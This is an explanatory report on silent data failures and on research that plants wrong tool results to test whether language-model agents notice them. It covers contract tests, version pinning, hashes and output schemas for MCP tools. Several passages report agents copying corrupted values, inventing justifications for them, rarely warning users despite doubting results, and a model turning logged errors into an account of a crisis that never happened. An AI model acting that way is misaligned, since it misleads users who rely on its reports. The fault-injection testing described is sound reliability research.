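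The upstream change in this case was that the files had grown. UKAuthority's *PHE confirms file size issue caused Covid-19 undercounting* reports that the agency confirmed some files had exceeded a maximum size. The limit had presumably been there for as long as the agency had used the spreadsheet, but it had no effect until a file became long enough, so a test with a short file would have passed. The fault resembles Singh and colleagues' example of an API that returned the first 1,000 of 10,000 records.

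Public Health England's *PHE statement on delayed reporting of COVID-19 cases* reports that 15,841 cases from 25 September to 2 October were missing from the daily totals. That is an average of almost 2,000 a day, though most came from the last few days. The agency kept publishing daily totals during that week, and readers could not tell the incomplete ones from the complete ones.

The repair made the data misleading in a second way. The agency added the missing cases to the totals for the following weekend, which ZME Science gives as 12,872 on Saturday and 22,961 on Sunday. Someone who saw only these totals would have concluded that cases had nearly doubled overnight. Without the 15,841 late additions, the weekend's total falls from 35,833 to 19,992, or about 10,000 a day.

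The error also meant that cases reached the contact-tracing system late, although everyone who had tested positive had received their result. The Conversation's *Why you should never use Excel to count coronavirus cases* notes that tracers therefore didn't immediately follow up other people who might have caught the virus. According to Digital Health, the health secretary, Matt Hancock, told Parliament that the agency had been using a "legacy system" and that there had been a decision in July to replace it.

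The agency found the fault overnight on 2 October, in the step that moved laboratory results into its reporting dashboards. The laboratories' files still contained every result, so comparing row counts before and after that step would have revealed the loss on the first day.

### New diagnosis codes in the United States

American hospitals and insurers record each diagnosis as a code from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD). On 1 October 2015 they moved from the ninth revision to the tenth, and many old codes did not match new ones one-to-one. *A narrative review of the impact of the transition to ICD-10* describes an analysis of 24,008 billing diagnoses from Illinois, in which 36% of the translations from old codes to new ones were ambiguous or complex.

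Nobody hid this change, and the new codes look different from the old ones. But researchers usually group codes into categories, such as "psychoses", and count the patients in each category every month. After the switch, the category has the same name and its count is still a whole number, but it includes a slightly different set of patients. Someone who sees only the monthly counts has no sign that the definition has changed.

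The same review cites a study of hospital patients covered by Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people. When the new codes arrived in October 2015, recorded cardiac arrhythmias fell abruptly by 8.9% and recorded psychoses rose by 10.9%. A coding change like this can change the number of recorded cases without any change in patients' health, and the step remains in any series that crosses that date unless an analyst adjusts for it.

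*Diagnostic Category Prevalence in 3 Classification Systems* tested whether sudden rises in diagnoses were real, using insurance records from 2010 to 2017 that covered about 22 million people in an average month. The new diagnosis codes accounted for 99.8% of diagnoses in October 2015, so the switch was almost instantaneous. The insured people's average age, sex and type of insurance showed no notable change that month. Counts in the broad chapters of the classification, such as all diseases of one body system, showed no large jumps either, although more than half of the chapters had small breaks that a statistical test could detect. If many more people had fallen ill, these broad counts should have risen too, so the larger jumps in narrower categories mostly reflect how the new codes classified patients.

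Researchers can estimate the size of such a step with an interrupted time series, a method that Slavova, Costich and colleagues (2018), in *Interrupted time series design*, applied to hospital stays for injuries. A standard form of the model is

```
y(t)  =  a  +  b × t  +  c × D(t)  +  d × (t − T) × D(t)
```

Here y(t) is the count in month t, T is the month of the switch, and D(t) is 0 before the switch and 1 from then on. The first two terms describe the old trend, c is the step at the switch, and d is any change in slope afterwards. *Impact of ICD-9-CM to ICD-10-CM coding transition on trauma hospitalization trends* used this design with data from 12 states, covering 57 months before the switch and 27 after.

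The method attributes the whole step to the new codes, so it can mislead if something else happened in the same month. It also requires the date of the change, which health researchers knew in advance but users of a silently changed tool would first have to find.

### How long discovery took

The times below run from the first affected data until somebody publicly identified the problem. In both ship cases, some specialists had known or suspected part of the answer earlier.

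| Case | Kind of change | Time to discovery | What revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sea temperatures, 1945 | Different ships and a different way of measuring | About 63 years | Removing natural variation, then comparing sea with land |
| Japanese ship records, from 1933 | Lost decimals | About 86 years | Comparing readings from nearby ships |
| Google Flu Trends, from 2011 | Disputed: new search features, news coverage or a weak model | About 18 months | Comparing estimates with CDC figures |
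| COVID-19 cases in England, 2020 | Files longer than a spreadsheet could hold | About a week | Investigating the step that loaded laboratory results |
| US diagnosis codes, 2015 | New definitions under old category names | None: announced in advance | Comparing counts before and after a known date |

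## Testing whether an agent notices a wrong result

The errors in the previous section misled people for anywhere from a week to 86 years. To see how language-model agents compare, researchers plant wrong results in a tool's output and watch what the agents do.

In *Tools Fail*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2024) first tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Command-R, Command-R+ and Gemini 1.5 with a broken calculator. They gave the models arithmetic problems such as 9 × (20 + 7), along with a calculator result in which they had replaced a digit, changed the magnitude or flipped the sign. Accuracy was up to 47 percentage points lower than the models' best without a calculator, and the models often copied the wrong number and invented a justification for it.

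The models did better when they only had to accept or reject a result. With a mixture of 300 correct and 300 wrong results, GPT-4 judged 92% correctly, although it had solved only 76% of the problems with the broken calculator. But asking a model to accept or reject a result implies that the result might be wrong. A working agent usually gets no such warning, so later researchers planted the error in the middle of a longer task.

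### How to plant a wrong result

Suppose the online shop's agent has to add a surcharge to every parcel over 5 kg. A test of whether it notices a wrong weight could run as follows:

1. The tester adds code to the harness that intercepts the tool's responses.
2. The agent calls `get_parcel("P-1042")`, and the call succeeds as usual.
3. The added code replaces the weight of 2.40 with 5.29 and keeps the field's name and type.
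4. The shop's database still says 2.40 kg, so the tester knows the right outcome.
5. The tester also runs the task several times without a fault and scores those runs in the same way.

The fault-free runs matter because agents sometimes complain about correct results, and the same agent can finish the same task differently on two occasions.

The tester can then measure four things:

| Outcome | In the parcel example | How researchers measure it |
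|---|---|---|
| Noticing | The agent writes that 5.29 kg looks wrong | A person or another model reads what the agent wrote |
| Checking | It calls the tool again or looks for the weight elsewhere | They count tool calls or read the transcript |
| Changing plan | It holds back the surcharge | They compare its next action with the one before |
| Recovering | The customer pays the right price | They compare the final answer or database with the correct one |

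An agent can do one of these without the others. It might call the tool again out of habit, or charge the right price by luck. If the surcharge began at 10 kg, for instance, the wrong weight would not change the price.

The tester must also choose whether the fault happens once or every time. After a silent change, a second call would return 5.29 again, but many tests corrupt only one response, so an agent can recover by repeating the call. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested the model Qwen2.5-7B on questions that required several searches and scored its answers from 0 to 100 by their overlap with the correct ones. The model scored 44.8 with correct search results, 39.1 when only the first result was misleading, and 4.7 when the results were consistently misleading. It scored 22.3 when the search tool returned no evidence, so it did worse with consistently misleading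 results than with none.

### How often agents notice

Obada Kraishan's *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* compares wrong values with explicit errors. Its 24 tasks came from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark whose simulated environments include a file system, a travel-booking service and a car's controls. In each faulty run, one call timed out, failed because the tool was missing or a parameter had a new name, or returned a wrong value. The test code created wrong values by changing a number by 20–60%, dropping an item from a list or replacing a field.

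Kraishan tested six models: standard and reasoning versions of Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek (V3 and R1) and Qwen3. A reasoning model works through a problem at length before it answers. Kraishan ran 1,920 trials and analysed 1,694, excluding those where the planned fault never occurred.

| What happened to the call | Agent treated the result as a problem | Run ended in the same state as a fault-free run |
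|---|---|---|
| It succeeded normally | 26.8% | 63.3% |
| It returned a wrong value | 58.8% | 60.4% |
| It timed out | 91.6% | 59.6% |
| The tool was missing | 91.2% | 39.9% |
| A parameter had a new name | 91.2% | 59.2% |

The three explicit errors require different responses, but agents noticed them equally often, 91.3% of the time overall. Kraishan concludes that agents react to the error message rather than to what the tool returns.

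The figure of 58.8% probably overstates how often agents noticed the wrong value, because they reported a problem in 26.8% of runs where the call had succeeded normally. If they would have made those remarks anyway, whether or not there was a fault, the share x that really noticed is given by

```
0.588  =  0.268  +  (1 − 0.268) × x,   so   x ≈ 0.44
```

The same calculation gives 0.88 for explicit errors. An agent's complaint is weak evidence of a fault, because a complaint is 0.588/0.268 ≈ 2.2 times as probable when the value is wrong as when it is right. If the probability of a fault was 5% before the complaint, it is about 10% afterward.

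The table's last column, where wrong values seem to do little harm, compares only the state of the simulated environment. Telling a customer that the parcel weighs 5.29 kg leaves the database unchanged, so the run can still count as a recovery. The measure is also noisy, since two fault-free runs of the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time.

Noticing is hard to measure too. Another language model judged whether each agent had treated a result as a problem, without knowing whether there had been a fault. It agreed with Kraishan's labels in 85.9% of the 92 trials that both had labelled, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.69 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). A finer scheme, which separated agents that acknowledged a problem from those that explained it away, reached only 0.47, and Kraishan drew no conclusions from it. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* reports a similar difficulty.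 Two model judges reached a kappa of 0.58 when they labelled agents' behaviour, but 0.91 when they compared final answers with the truth.

### How often the wrong value reaches the answer

In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) looked mainly at final answers. They tested 14 models from the Qwen, Gemini, Gemma, GPT, DeepSeek and Muse families with three tools: a web search, a second model that summarized documents, and a program that ran code for arithmetic. Their adoption rate is the share of runs in which the planted error ended up in the agent's final answer. Their override rate is the same share for only the questions the model usually answered correctly without the tool.

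| Tool | Example of a plausible error | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | Olaf Scholz, a former chancellor of Germany, appears as the current one | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Document summaries | A summary replaces a paper's main claim with a false one | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code for arithmetic | The result is too large or too small by a factor of up to 2 | 35.5% | 33.5% |

Agents resisted absurd errors better, but when the search results gave an unrelated answer, such as "11" for the German chancellor, they still adopted it 12.6% of the time. In arithmetic, they adopted 56.3% of the plausible errors that kept the correct sign but only 14.7% of those that reversed it. A change of units or definition usually keeps the sign, so agents wouldn't have this clue.

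The agents often doubted wrong results but rarely warned the user. Most made more tool calls when the results were wrong, especially in arithmetic. Yang and colleagues also read the reasoning of two Qwen3 models in the arithmetic runs where they had given the wrong number. The smaller model mentioned a conflict in 87.9% of these runs and the correct value in 73.0%, compared with 96.0% and 64.2% for the larger one. The correct-value figures are firmer evidence, because the researchers also counted remarks about formatting or rounding as conflicts. Across the search and arithmetic tests, only 4.2% of the answers containing a planted error warned the user, and two-thirds of those warnings came from one model, Muse Glimmer.

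The arithmetic prompt told the models to use the tool, which may partly explain why a model would work out the right number and then report the wrong one. In a further experiment with six models, Yang and colleagues presented the same wrong outputs as information from the user instead of the tool. In arithmetic, the rate at which models adopted the wrong answer fell from 40.2% to 1.8%, though their access to tools also differed between the two conditions. In web search, the change made little difference.

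A wrong value can do more damage in a long task, because the next tool may depend on it. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Fail*, built a benchmark called ToolMaze with 400 tasks, most of which need between five and eleven tool calls. They crossed two properties of a fault: whether it was explicit or silent, and whether it happened once or persisted. They tested nine models with an ordinary prompt and with a hint that tools might return bad data. The table gives the share of tasks that three of them completed:

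| Model | Hint | No fault | Explicit, once | Explicit, persistent | Silent, once | Silent, persistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | No | 77.0% | 49.0% | 27.0% | 5.8% | 6.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Yes | 76.3% | 75.5% | 39.5% | 27.8% | 25.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | No | 71.3% | 59.8% | 30.0% | 6.8% | 9.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Yes | 68.8% | 65.3% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 34.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | No | 56.5% | 36.5% | 22.8% | 9.5% | 7.3% |
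| MiniMax-M2.7 | Yes | 55.5% | 44.3% | 25.3% | 9.3% | 9.0% |

The other six were GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.1 and three Qwen models.

These success rates are much lower than the 58.8% of wrong values that Kraishan's agents treated as a problem, but they measure more than whether an agent noticed the fault. To succeed in ToolMaze, an agent also had to work around the fault and complete every remaining step. The low rates are still striking because many of the planted errors were crude, such as physically impossible values, irrelevant responses and missing fields that a schema check could have caught.

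### Whether reasoning helps

Kraishan found that reasoning models noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often than standard models from the same family, across all four kinds of fault. They changed their next action 10.4 points more often, but their recovery rate was not reliably different.

Yang and colleagues, by contrast, found that the reasoning version of the larger Qwen3 model adopted fewer wrong results than the standard version. The rate fell from 37.9% to 19.2% for plausible arithmetic errors and from 75.7% to 57.7% in web search. Model family doesn't explain the disagreement, because Kraishan also tested Qwen3 and found that its reasoning version noticed errors 16.6 percentage points less often.

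Part of the explanation may be that Kraishan counted only what an agent wrote outside its private reasoning, so a reasoning model that privately doubted a result but didn't mention it afterwards counted as not having noticed. The tasks also differed. With enough thought, a model can redo a sum or remember who the chancellor is, but it can't work out how much parcel P-1042 weighs. Reasoning probably helps most when the model could have found the answer without the tool.

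### Whether telling an agent to check helps

In further trials with the two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5, Kraishan added a line to the prompt telling the agent to check briefly, after every call, whether the result was what it expected. This made no measurable difference. The models treated 60.6% of wrong values as a problem without the line and 59.6% with it.

Sun and colleagues found that a short warning about the calculator raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 46% to 81% when it reasoned step by step, while GPT-4 improved only from 86% to 89%. In tests by Yang and colleagues, an instruction to verify conflicting results with further tool calls reduced adoption of wrong results from 75.4% to 70.0% in search and from 40.2% to 30.4% in arithmetic, with almost no loss of accuracy when the tools were right. An instruction to compare results with the model's own knowledge reduced adoption in search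 to 67.6%, but also lowered accuracy with correct results from 94.2% to 90.9%.

The most successful method was to require the agent to check its work. In *When Tools Lie*, Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi (2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 on 31 mathematical problems, corrupting at most one tool result in each. After the agent submitted an answer, the harness prompted it to check its reasoning and tool use and submit again. On the corrupted problems, this raised accuracy from 72.4% to 100% for Haiku and from 81.5% to 100% for Sonnet. When checking was optional, accuracy was only 79–85%, largely because the agents often didn't check. Each of these figures comes from fewer than 30 runs, and the improvement for Sonnet could be due to chance.

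Kraishan tested Claude Haiku 4.5, as did Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi, so the difference probably lies in the tests. A separate step before the final answer is harder to neglect than a general instruction at the start of a long task. The mathematical problems were also easy enough to solve without the tool, and the fault occurred only once. In 11 of the 55 corrupted runs with a forced second look, the agent repeated the same call and received the correct value. Repeating the call wouldn't help with a parcel tool that had switched to pounds, because the tool would return pounds again.

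ToolMaze's more detailed hint told agents to consider whether values were reasonable and fields were present, and to stop and report the problem if they couldn't complete a step. Stopping counted as success when a fault was persistent and there was no other tool, so the instruction to stop may explain some of the improvement. Dip and colleagues found that, after a warning, allowing the answer "cannot be determined" cut wrong answers from 70.1% to 18.2%. But Gemini 3.1 Pro improved most on silent faults that occurred once, where the agent had to try again rather than stop. MiniMax-M2.7 hardly improved on silent faults.

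Zhang and colleagues found that sceptical prompts helped only a little when results were persistently misleading. Qwen2.5-7B was more likely to fail when it expressed more uncertainty in its first step. The researchers also tried accepting a result only if repeated queries gave consistent answers. This sometimes helped Qwen2.5-7B but made Llama-3.1-8B perform worse, because an agent that rejects a result has to rely on its own knowledge.

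None of these tests shows that a prompt alone lets an agent catch a persistent, believable error in a value it can't work out for itself. The parcel tool's silent changes all cause errors of this kind.

### Whether larger and newer models do better

Across six models with downloadable weights, Zhu and colleagues estimated that a tenfold increase in size added 17.9 percentage points to the share of tasks completed when there were no faults, but only 4.9 points to the rate of recovery from faults. Six models from several families are weak evidence of a trend, and the recovery rate combines explicit and silent faults. Within the Qwen3.5 family, models with 35 billion and 397 billion parameters each completed about 42% of tasks when there were no faults. With a silent fault that occurred once, the smaller model completed 6.3% and the larger 3.3%. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*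 (2026), which modelled its faults on incidents from 1,774 repositories of MCP software, also concludes that larger models aren't necessarily more tolerant of faults.

In Yang and colleagues' tests, larger models generally adopted fewer errors, but not with every tool. The larger Gemma 4 adopted 22.5% of plausible errors in summaries and the smaller one 61.4%, but their rates in arithmetic were almost the same. The larger GPT-OSS did slightly worse than the smaller one in arithmetic.

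Yang and colleagues also gave 90 of the search questions to four stronger models. Of the plausible errors each model saw, GPT-5.4 adopted 52.0%, Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 59.3%, Claude Opus 4.8 adopted 49.2% and Grok 4.6 adopted 48.9%. These rates are lower than the main group's average of 68.0%, though each has a margin of error of roughly 10 points or more. Even on questions they had answered correctly without searching, the four models adopted between 33% and 40% of the errors.

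Larger models may resist more errors because they know more of the answers. Sun and colleagues found that models were better at spotting wrong results on problems they could easily solve. If that is the main reason, using a larger model will help much less with private data, such as a shop's parcel weights, than with public facts.

Anthropic has since released Claude Opus 5.5, so these rates may be out of date. Newer tests may also measure recovery more directly. For example, *AgentFaultBench* (2026) compares the agent's work with the true state of an isolated copy of GitLab, an application for managing software projects.

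### Silent failures in a running system

Tests like these last minutes, and the tester knows where the fault is. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, describes what happened in a personal assistant that ran continuously, with about 40 scheduled jobs and eight providers of language models. Over eight weeks, Wu documented 22 incidents in which something had failed while every automatic indicator still reported success. They had lasted between 13 hours and 60 days. Wu sorted them by how the error had escaped notice:

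| How the error escaped notice | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The operating environment behaved unexpectedly | 1, with 6 related events | A messaging app folded messages longer than about 4,000 characters |
| The code relied on a wrong assumption | 4 | A program looked for a file in three wrong places and ran without its filter for five days |
| Software swallowed an error or lost its cause | 5 | 67 automatic checks ran no code for months and always passed |
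| A language model turned faulty input into a believable account | 4 | Error messages became a report on a "Hugging Face platform crisis" |
| Somebody missed an operational step, or a diagnostic tool gave false reassurance | 8 | Backups to an external disk failed for 60 days |

The report on the platform crisis originated with a malformed character in some scraped text. The character cut a request short, and the request failed with an explicit error, but a logging fault put the error message where the notes should have been. A language model then looked for themes in those notes and wrote an analysis of a crisis that had never happened. Agents in Kraishan's tests noticed about nine in ten explicit errors, but this error no longer looked like an error when it reached the model.

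People discovered about 70% of the silent failures by reading what the assistant sent them. They noticed, for example, that a digest looked shallow or that the previous day's analysis hadn't arrived. The system's 4,286 automated tests found almost none, partly because a fault that a test caught immediately wasn't counted as a silent failure.

Other discoveries took more work. Wu found the 67 empty checks after deliberately breaking something that a new check should have caught and seeing the check still pass. For the failed backups, Wu ruled out six explanations before finding in the operating system's log that scheduled jobs lacked permission to use the disk. The diagnostic tools had lacked permission too, so they had returned nothing, which the system recorded as normal.

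These proportions come from one system with an attentive owner, and Wu and an AI assistant classified the incidents themselves. Few of the incidents involved an outside tool that had changed its output, and the data exclude any failure that nobody had noticed by the end of the study. Even so, a person who reads the output every day has an advantage over an agent in the middle of a single task, because the person can compare each day's output with earlier output.

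Wu now sets aside half an hour a week to read the assistant's output and has a language model review it daily. The model has found real faults, including an invented claim, but it also had bugs, one of which caused it to report a complete message as cut off.

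## Writing down what a tool promises and testing that it still holds

An agent that receives 5.29 for parcel P-1042 can't know that the weight should be 2.40 unless somebody has recorded what `weight` means or what its value should be. Programmers who build systems from many separate services have the same problem, and they usually handle it with a contract test, which automatically checks that a tool still behaves in the way a particular user relies on. Ordinary code runs the test, so it works whether or not a model detects a problem.

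### Contracts written by the user

Robinson (2006), in *Consumer-Driven Contracts*, starts from a product search service with two users, a marketing application and a reseller's website. Each search result includes an `InStock` field, which the service fills through a resource-intensive call to an old inventory system. Neither user needs the field, but both check every response against the full schema, so removing `InStock` would break both.

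Robinson proposes that each user check only the parts of the response it needs, and give those checks to the provider to run as tests. The provider can then drop `InStock` safely. If it wanted to drop `Price`, the failing tests would show which users depended on it. But Robinson's sample checks only require certain fields to be present, so they would still pass if `Price` switched from dollars to euros.

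Pact is a tool for writing and running such tests. Pact calls the user of a service the consumer and describes roughly this sequence:

1. The consumer's developers write down a request and the smallest response that would meet their needs.
2. Their test sends the request to a mock provider, which returns that response, and confirms that the consumer's code handles it correctly.
3. Pact saves the request and response in a file, the contract.
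4. The provider's developers load any data the request depends on, such as a particular customer. Pact replays the request against the real service and checks that the response contains at least what the contract requires.

A shared server called a broker then records which versions of the two programs have passed together. In an example from Pact's *Overview*, version 2 of a consumer fails with version 4 of the provider, which lacks something the consumer needs, and version 5 of the provider fixes the problem. Before a release, the deployment script runs a command that checks the broker's records to see whether the new version has passed with the versions already running. According to Pact's *Provider verification results*, the command exits with an error if a test has failed or is missing, which halts the release if the script is set to stop on errors.

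Whether a contract test catches a silent change depends on how strictly it compares values. By default, Pact requires the value in the response to equal the one in the contract, but it advises developers to loosen this rule on the grounds that the value usually doesn't matter as long as its type matches. This makes sense for teams mainly worried about missing or renamed fields, because exact matching makes tests fail whenever someone edits the test data. But a test that compares only types would accept a weight in pounds even if the caller expected another unit.

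### A contract for the parcel tool

The online shop's agent adds a surcharge to heavy parcels and reports how many parcels went out each month. It needs gross weights in kilograms from the carrier's scales, and counts that include returned parcels. To test for both, the shop sends itself a parcel, T-1, with 8.8 kg of goods in 1.2 kg of packaging. The carrier's scales show 10.0 kg. The shop rounds the weight up and declares 11.0 kg on the form.

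```
Contract between the shop's agent and the parcel tool

1. Weight
   Known facts:  T-1 weighs 10.0 kg on the carrier's scales,
                 including 1.2 kg of packaging; declared as 11.0 kg
   Request:      get_parcel("T-1")
   Must return:  weight between 9.95 and 10.05

2. Monthly count
   Known facts:  1,240 parcels sent in October 2026, 62 of them returned
   Request:      count_parcels({"month": "2026-10"})
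   Must return:  count equal to 1240
```

Both requests are known-answer calls, fixed requests whose correct result is already known. Each of the four silent changes breaks one of them:

| Change | Required answer | Answer after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Units: kilograms to pounds | 10.0 | 22.05 |
| Defaults: returned parcels left out | 1,240 | 1,178 |
| Meaning: gross weight to net | 10.0 | 8.8 |
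| Data source: scales to sellers' declarations | 10.0 | 11.0 |

A schema check would accept every answer in the last column.

The contract works because of the test parcel the shop chose. If the shop had declared exactly 10.0 kg, the answer would have stayed at 10.0 when the data source changed. If it had used a 20-gram plastic bag, the net weight would have been 9.98 kg, which is within the tolerance. Similarly, a month without returns would give the same count before and after the defaults changed.

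### Known-answer calls without the provider's help

A carrier with thousands of customers is unlikely to run one shop's tests before each release. Robinson limits the method to a single enterprise or a closed community of services, and Pact advises against using it for public APIs, partly because a provider can't deal with each unknown user individually. Many tools that agents use are public APIs.

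The shop itself can still send the two requests to the live tool on a schedule. This can't block the carrier's release, and it reveals a change only after it has happened. If the harness makes the calls every hour, up to an hour of results may be wrong before the alarm, or half an hour on average if changes come at random times. Calling just before an expensive action shortens the gap.

Testing the live tool can also catch changes that a test before release might miss. In a Pact test, the provider loads parcel T-1 into a test copy of its system. If the weights later start coming from sellers' declarations, the live tool would receive those declarations, but the test copy might never receive them.

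A correct answer to a known-answer call is much better evidence than an ordinary successful call. A tool that had switched entirely to pounds would not return 10.0 for T-1, so one correct answer practically rules out that change at that moment. The evidence is weaker when a provider updates its servers gradually. If a share f of the servers has changed and each request goes to a random server, the chance that n known-answer calls all miss the change is

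```
P(all n calls miss it)  =  (1 − f)^n
```

If half the servers have changed, one call misses the change 50% of the time and five calls all miss it 3% of the time. If a tenth have changed, it takes 29 calls to bring the chance of missing it below 5%.

Old test cases can also stop being useful. If the carrier switches to declared weights for new parcels only, T-1 will still show 10.0 kg. The shop therefore needs to send a new test parcel from time to time.

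Chen and colleagues found that how well tests catch wrong repairs depends heavily on the choice of inputs. They built each repair task on a documented software change and measured how many wrong repairs would pass different tests before release. With typical inputs, 41.0% of the wrong repairs passed. Adding a single input, which the researchers had designed from the release note to exercise the change, cut this to 6.5%, and only 1.0% of correct repairs failed. Adding up to three inputs from an inexpensive language model, which was given the release note and the visible requirements, cut it to 7.0%, or 9.0% without three inputs that happened to match the researchers' hidden tests.

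These repairs were mostly choices from a menu of code fragments. When models wrote whole programs, the extra input cut the share of wrong programs that passed from 51.7% to 11.4% for gpt-oss-20b, but only from 71.3% to 48.1% for GPT-5.6 Luna, which made fewer mistakes. A designer also needs to know what changed, but many silent changes have no release note. The shop therefore has to guess in advance what might change, as it did with the packaging and the declared weight.

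### Pinned versions and stored hashes

Someone who runs a tool's software can pin it, meaning they keep using one exact version until a newer one has passed the contract tests. Kim and Kang give a good reason to do so. When a request to create a repository (a store for a project's code) gives only a name, version 1.3.0 of GitHub's MCP server makes the repository public, while version 1.4.0 makes it private. The new default is safer, but an agent that has read the description of 1.4 may leave out the privacy setting and have its call reach a server still running 1.3, which would make the repository public.

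Kim and Kang tested this with two copies of each version behind a program that spread requests among them at random. Every call that reached an old copy asked for a public repository. When the call explicitly requested a private one, both versions complied. Stating every setting that matters is therefore an easy defence against changed defaults, though you have to know which settings exist.

The version can also change while a call is waiting for a person's approval. In another test, GPT-5.6 Sol prepared a call without a recipient when the tool's description said such calls would go to a safe default. The tool then changed its default and notified the client that its list of tools had changed. In all 12 cases, the software still sent the original call, which went to the new default recipient.

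Pinning can also block harmless calls. Kim and Kang compared six waiting calls. Under the other version, three would still have created a private repository, and three would have created a public one. Pinning each call to its exact version stopped all six. Their method, which analyses the source code to predict what each call will do, let the three harmless calls through and blocked the rest.

Users can't pin a service that runs on someone else's computers. Even a pinned version of the parcel tool running on the shop's own computers would return pounds if the carrier's database started supplying them.

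When pinning is impossible, the harness can at least check whether the provider has changed a tool's published description or schemas. When somebody approves the tool, the harness computes and stores a hash of that text, which is a short fingerprint that changes if the text is edited. At every connection, it computes a new hash and compares it with the stored one. Users have to keep these records themselves because the public MCP registry lists servers and their versions, but *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) found no tool definitions in any of the registry's 72,606 version records.

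Kraishan also compared successive versions of 8,900 servers and found that 40.6% had changed their description or address while keeping the same identifiers. Many of these changes may be harmless rewording, but 370 servers had moved to a different host under the same registry name.

Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, followed the same registry for 89 days to see how often a stored hash would go out of date. Within 30 days, 11.9% of the entries had changed in some way, and 3.3% had a changed description. These descriptions are short summaries of whole servers, so the rates for the tool descriptions that agents read could be different. Many tools change over longer periods. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *MCPEvol-Bench*, traced 515 servers from their first release to their latest and found that 32.5% of the original tools had been modified and 22.1% withdrawn.

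Bharti recommends rechecking an entry whenever its hash changes and checking the whole catalogue periodically. Rechecking only the entries that had changed most in the past worked poorly. When limited to 5% of the entries, this method found about 20% of the known servers whose descriptions had changed. Hashes also need to be computed the same way each time. Bharti's first comparison raised 34 false alarms in 781 entries because one program removed stray spaces before hashing and the other didn't. For the parcel tool, a sensible response to a changed hash would be to rerun the contract immediately and involve a person only if it fails.

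An unchanged hash is no evidence that the tool behaves as before. Kim and Kang tested the read-only mode of DBHub, an MCP server for databases, by sending the same call five times to each of two versions. Version 0.22.2 altered the database every time and version 0.22.6 refused every time, although both versions had the same description. Upgrading would produce an explicit error, but going back to the older version would silently remove the protection. A known-answer call on a disposable test database would reveal the loss, because the correct answer is a refusal.

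### What an output schema can express

The Model Context Protocol specification of 28 July 2026 lets a server publish an output schema for each tool. If the server does, its results must conform to the schema, and the client should check that they do. In such standards "should" is weaker than "must", so a client can skip the check and still comply.

Since the July release, a tool's output can be any JSON value, such as a list or a single number, rather than only an object with named fields. Schemas can also contain conditions and alternatives. *Improving tool-call reliability with JSON Schema 2020-12* (Caldeira, 2026) demonstrates a condition with an imaginary bank that requires an approval code for transfers above $10,000. When the rule was only in the tool's description, a call without the code returned "transfer rejected", and the agent gave up. When the rule was in the schema, the error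 identified the missing field, and the agent copied the code from its instructions and completed the transfer. Caldeira arranged for the first call to lack the code, so the demonstration shows how a schema rule can help but doesn't measure how often it does.

The parcel tool could use conditions to require a weight for every delivered parcel. Its definition of the weight might look like this:

```
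"weight": {
  "type": "number",
  "exclusiveMinimum": 0,
  "description": "Gross weight in kilograms, from the carrier's scales"
}
```

A program that validates responses enforces the type and the minimum but ignores the description, and three of the four silent changes would alter only what is stated there. The program also misses the fourth, the change of defaults, because it checks the result against the output schema without using the request. The schema therefore can't require that a count include returned parcels when the request doesn't mention status, or that T-1 weigh 10.0 kg.

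A schema could set a maximum weight, but 5.29 would be below any realistic limit. It could also require a separate field for the unit, which would help if the provider updated that field whenever it changed the number. A tool that returns a bare number, as is now allowed, has nowhere to put a unit.

Clients may also be working from an old schema, because they can keep a copy of a server's tool list for as long as the server permits (Model Context Protocol, 2026). In the specification's example, the limit is five minutes.

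### SilentProbe and rules stated only in prose

Rules about requests have the same weakness when they appear only in a prose description. To measure how much this matters, Li and colleagues used SilentProbe, beginning with 2,501 public web API descriptions that together define 721,320 parameters. Only 7.5% of the parameters had a list of allowed values, and only 15.2% had any constraint a program could check, such as a list, format or numerical limit. In 40.1% of the API descriptions, at least one rule appeared in the prose but not in the schema.

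Li and colleagues then sent live commercial services slightly wrong requests of the kind a language model might produce, such as "vice_president" for "vp". For each parameter, they compared the results of a request without the parameter, one with a correct value and one with the altered value. If the altered value gave the same results as no value, the service had ignored it. If it gave no results where the correct value gave some, the service had misinterpreted it. They sent the request without the parameter twice and dropped five services whose results changed.

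They scored 219 altered requests to services from 27 vendors. The services interpreted 47 of these correctly. The other 172 divided sharply:

| Where the rule appeared | Explicit error | Silent failure |
|---|---|---|
| In the schema, in a form a program could check | 111 | 0 |
| In prose only | 17 | 44 |

The result is less surprising than it looks because all the requests went through Monid, a platform that gives customers access to many vendors' services and checks each request against the published schema. Monid's validator produced 110 of the 111 explicit errors for schema rules, so those requests never reached a vendor. The experiment shows that a schema rule works when some program enforces it, but not that the vendors would have rejected the requests themselves. MCP requires servers to validate their inputs, but a server that didn't could publish a strict schema and still fail silently.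 Several of the altered requests also tested the same parameter, so the totals overstate the independent evidence.

Li and colleagues disclose that they are affiliated with Monid. They argue that the findings are unflattering to the vendors on the platform and do not favour the platform itself. But they credit Monid's validator with nearly every clean rejection, which is good publicity for Monid. Their audit of public documents doesn't depend on Monid, and they have released the records of their calls.

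In the agent test, twelve models searched for people through a live service. The description of the `department` parameter gave only one of the 18 accepted terms, "executive", as an example. Models looking for engineers or security staff had to guess the right term, and all 88 attempts failed silently. Two other parameters had their allowed values written out in prose, and models failed in only 9 of 178 attempts to use them. Li and colleagues had found the accepted terms for `department` by trial and error. After they listed these terms in the schema, failures fell to 0 of 89 attempts.

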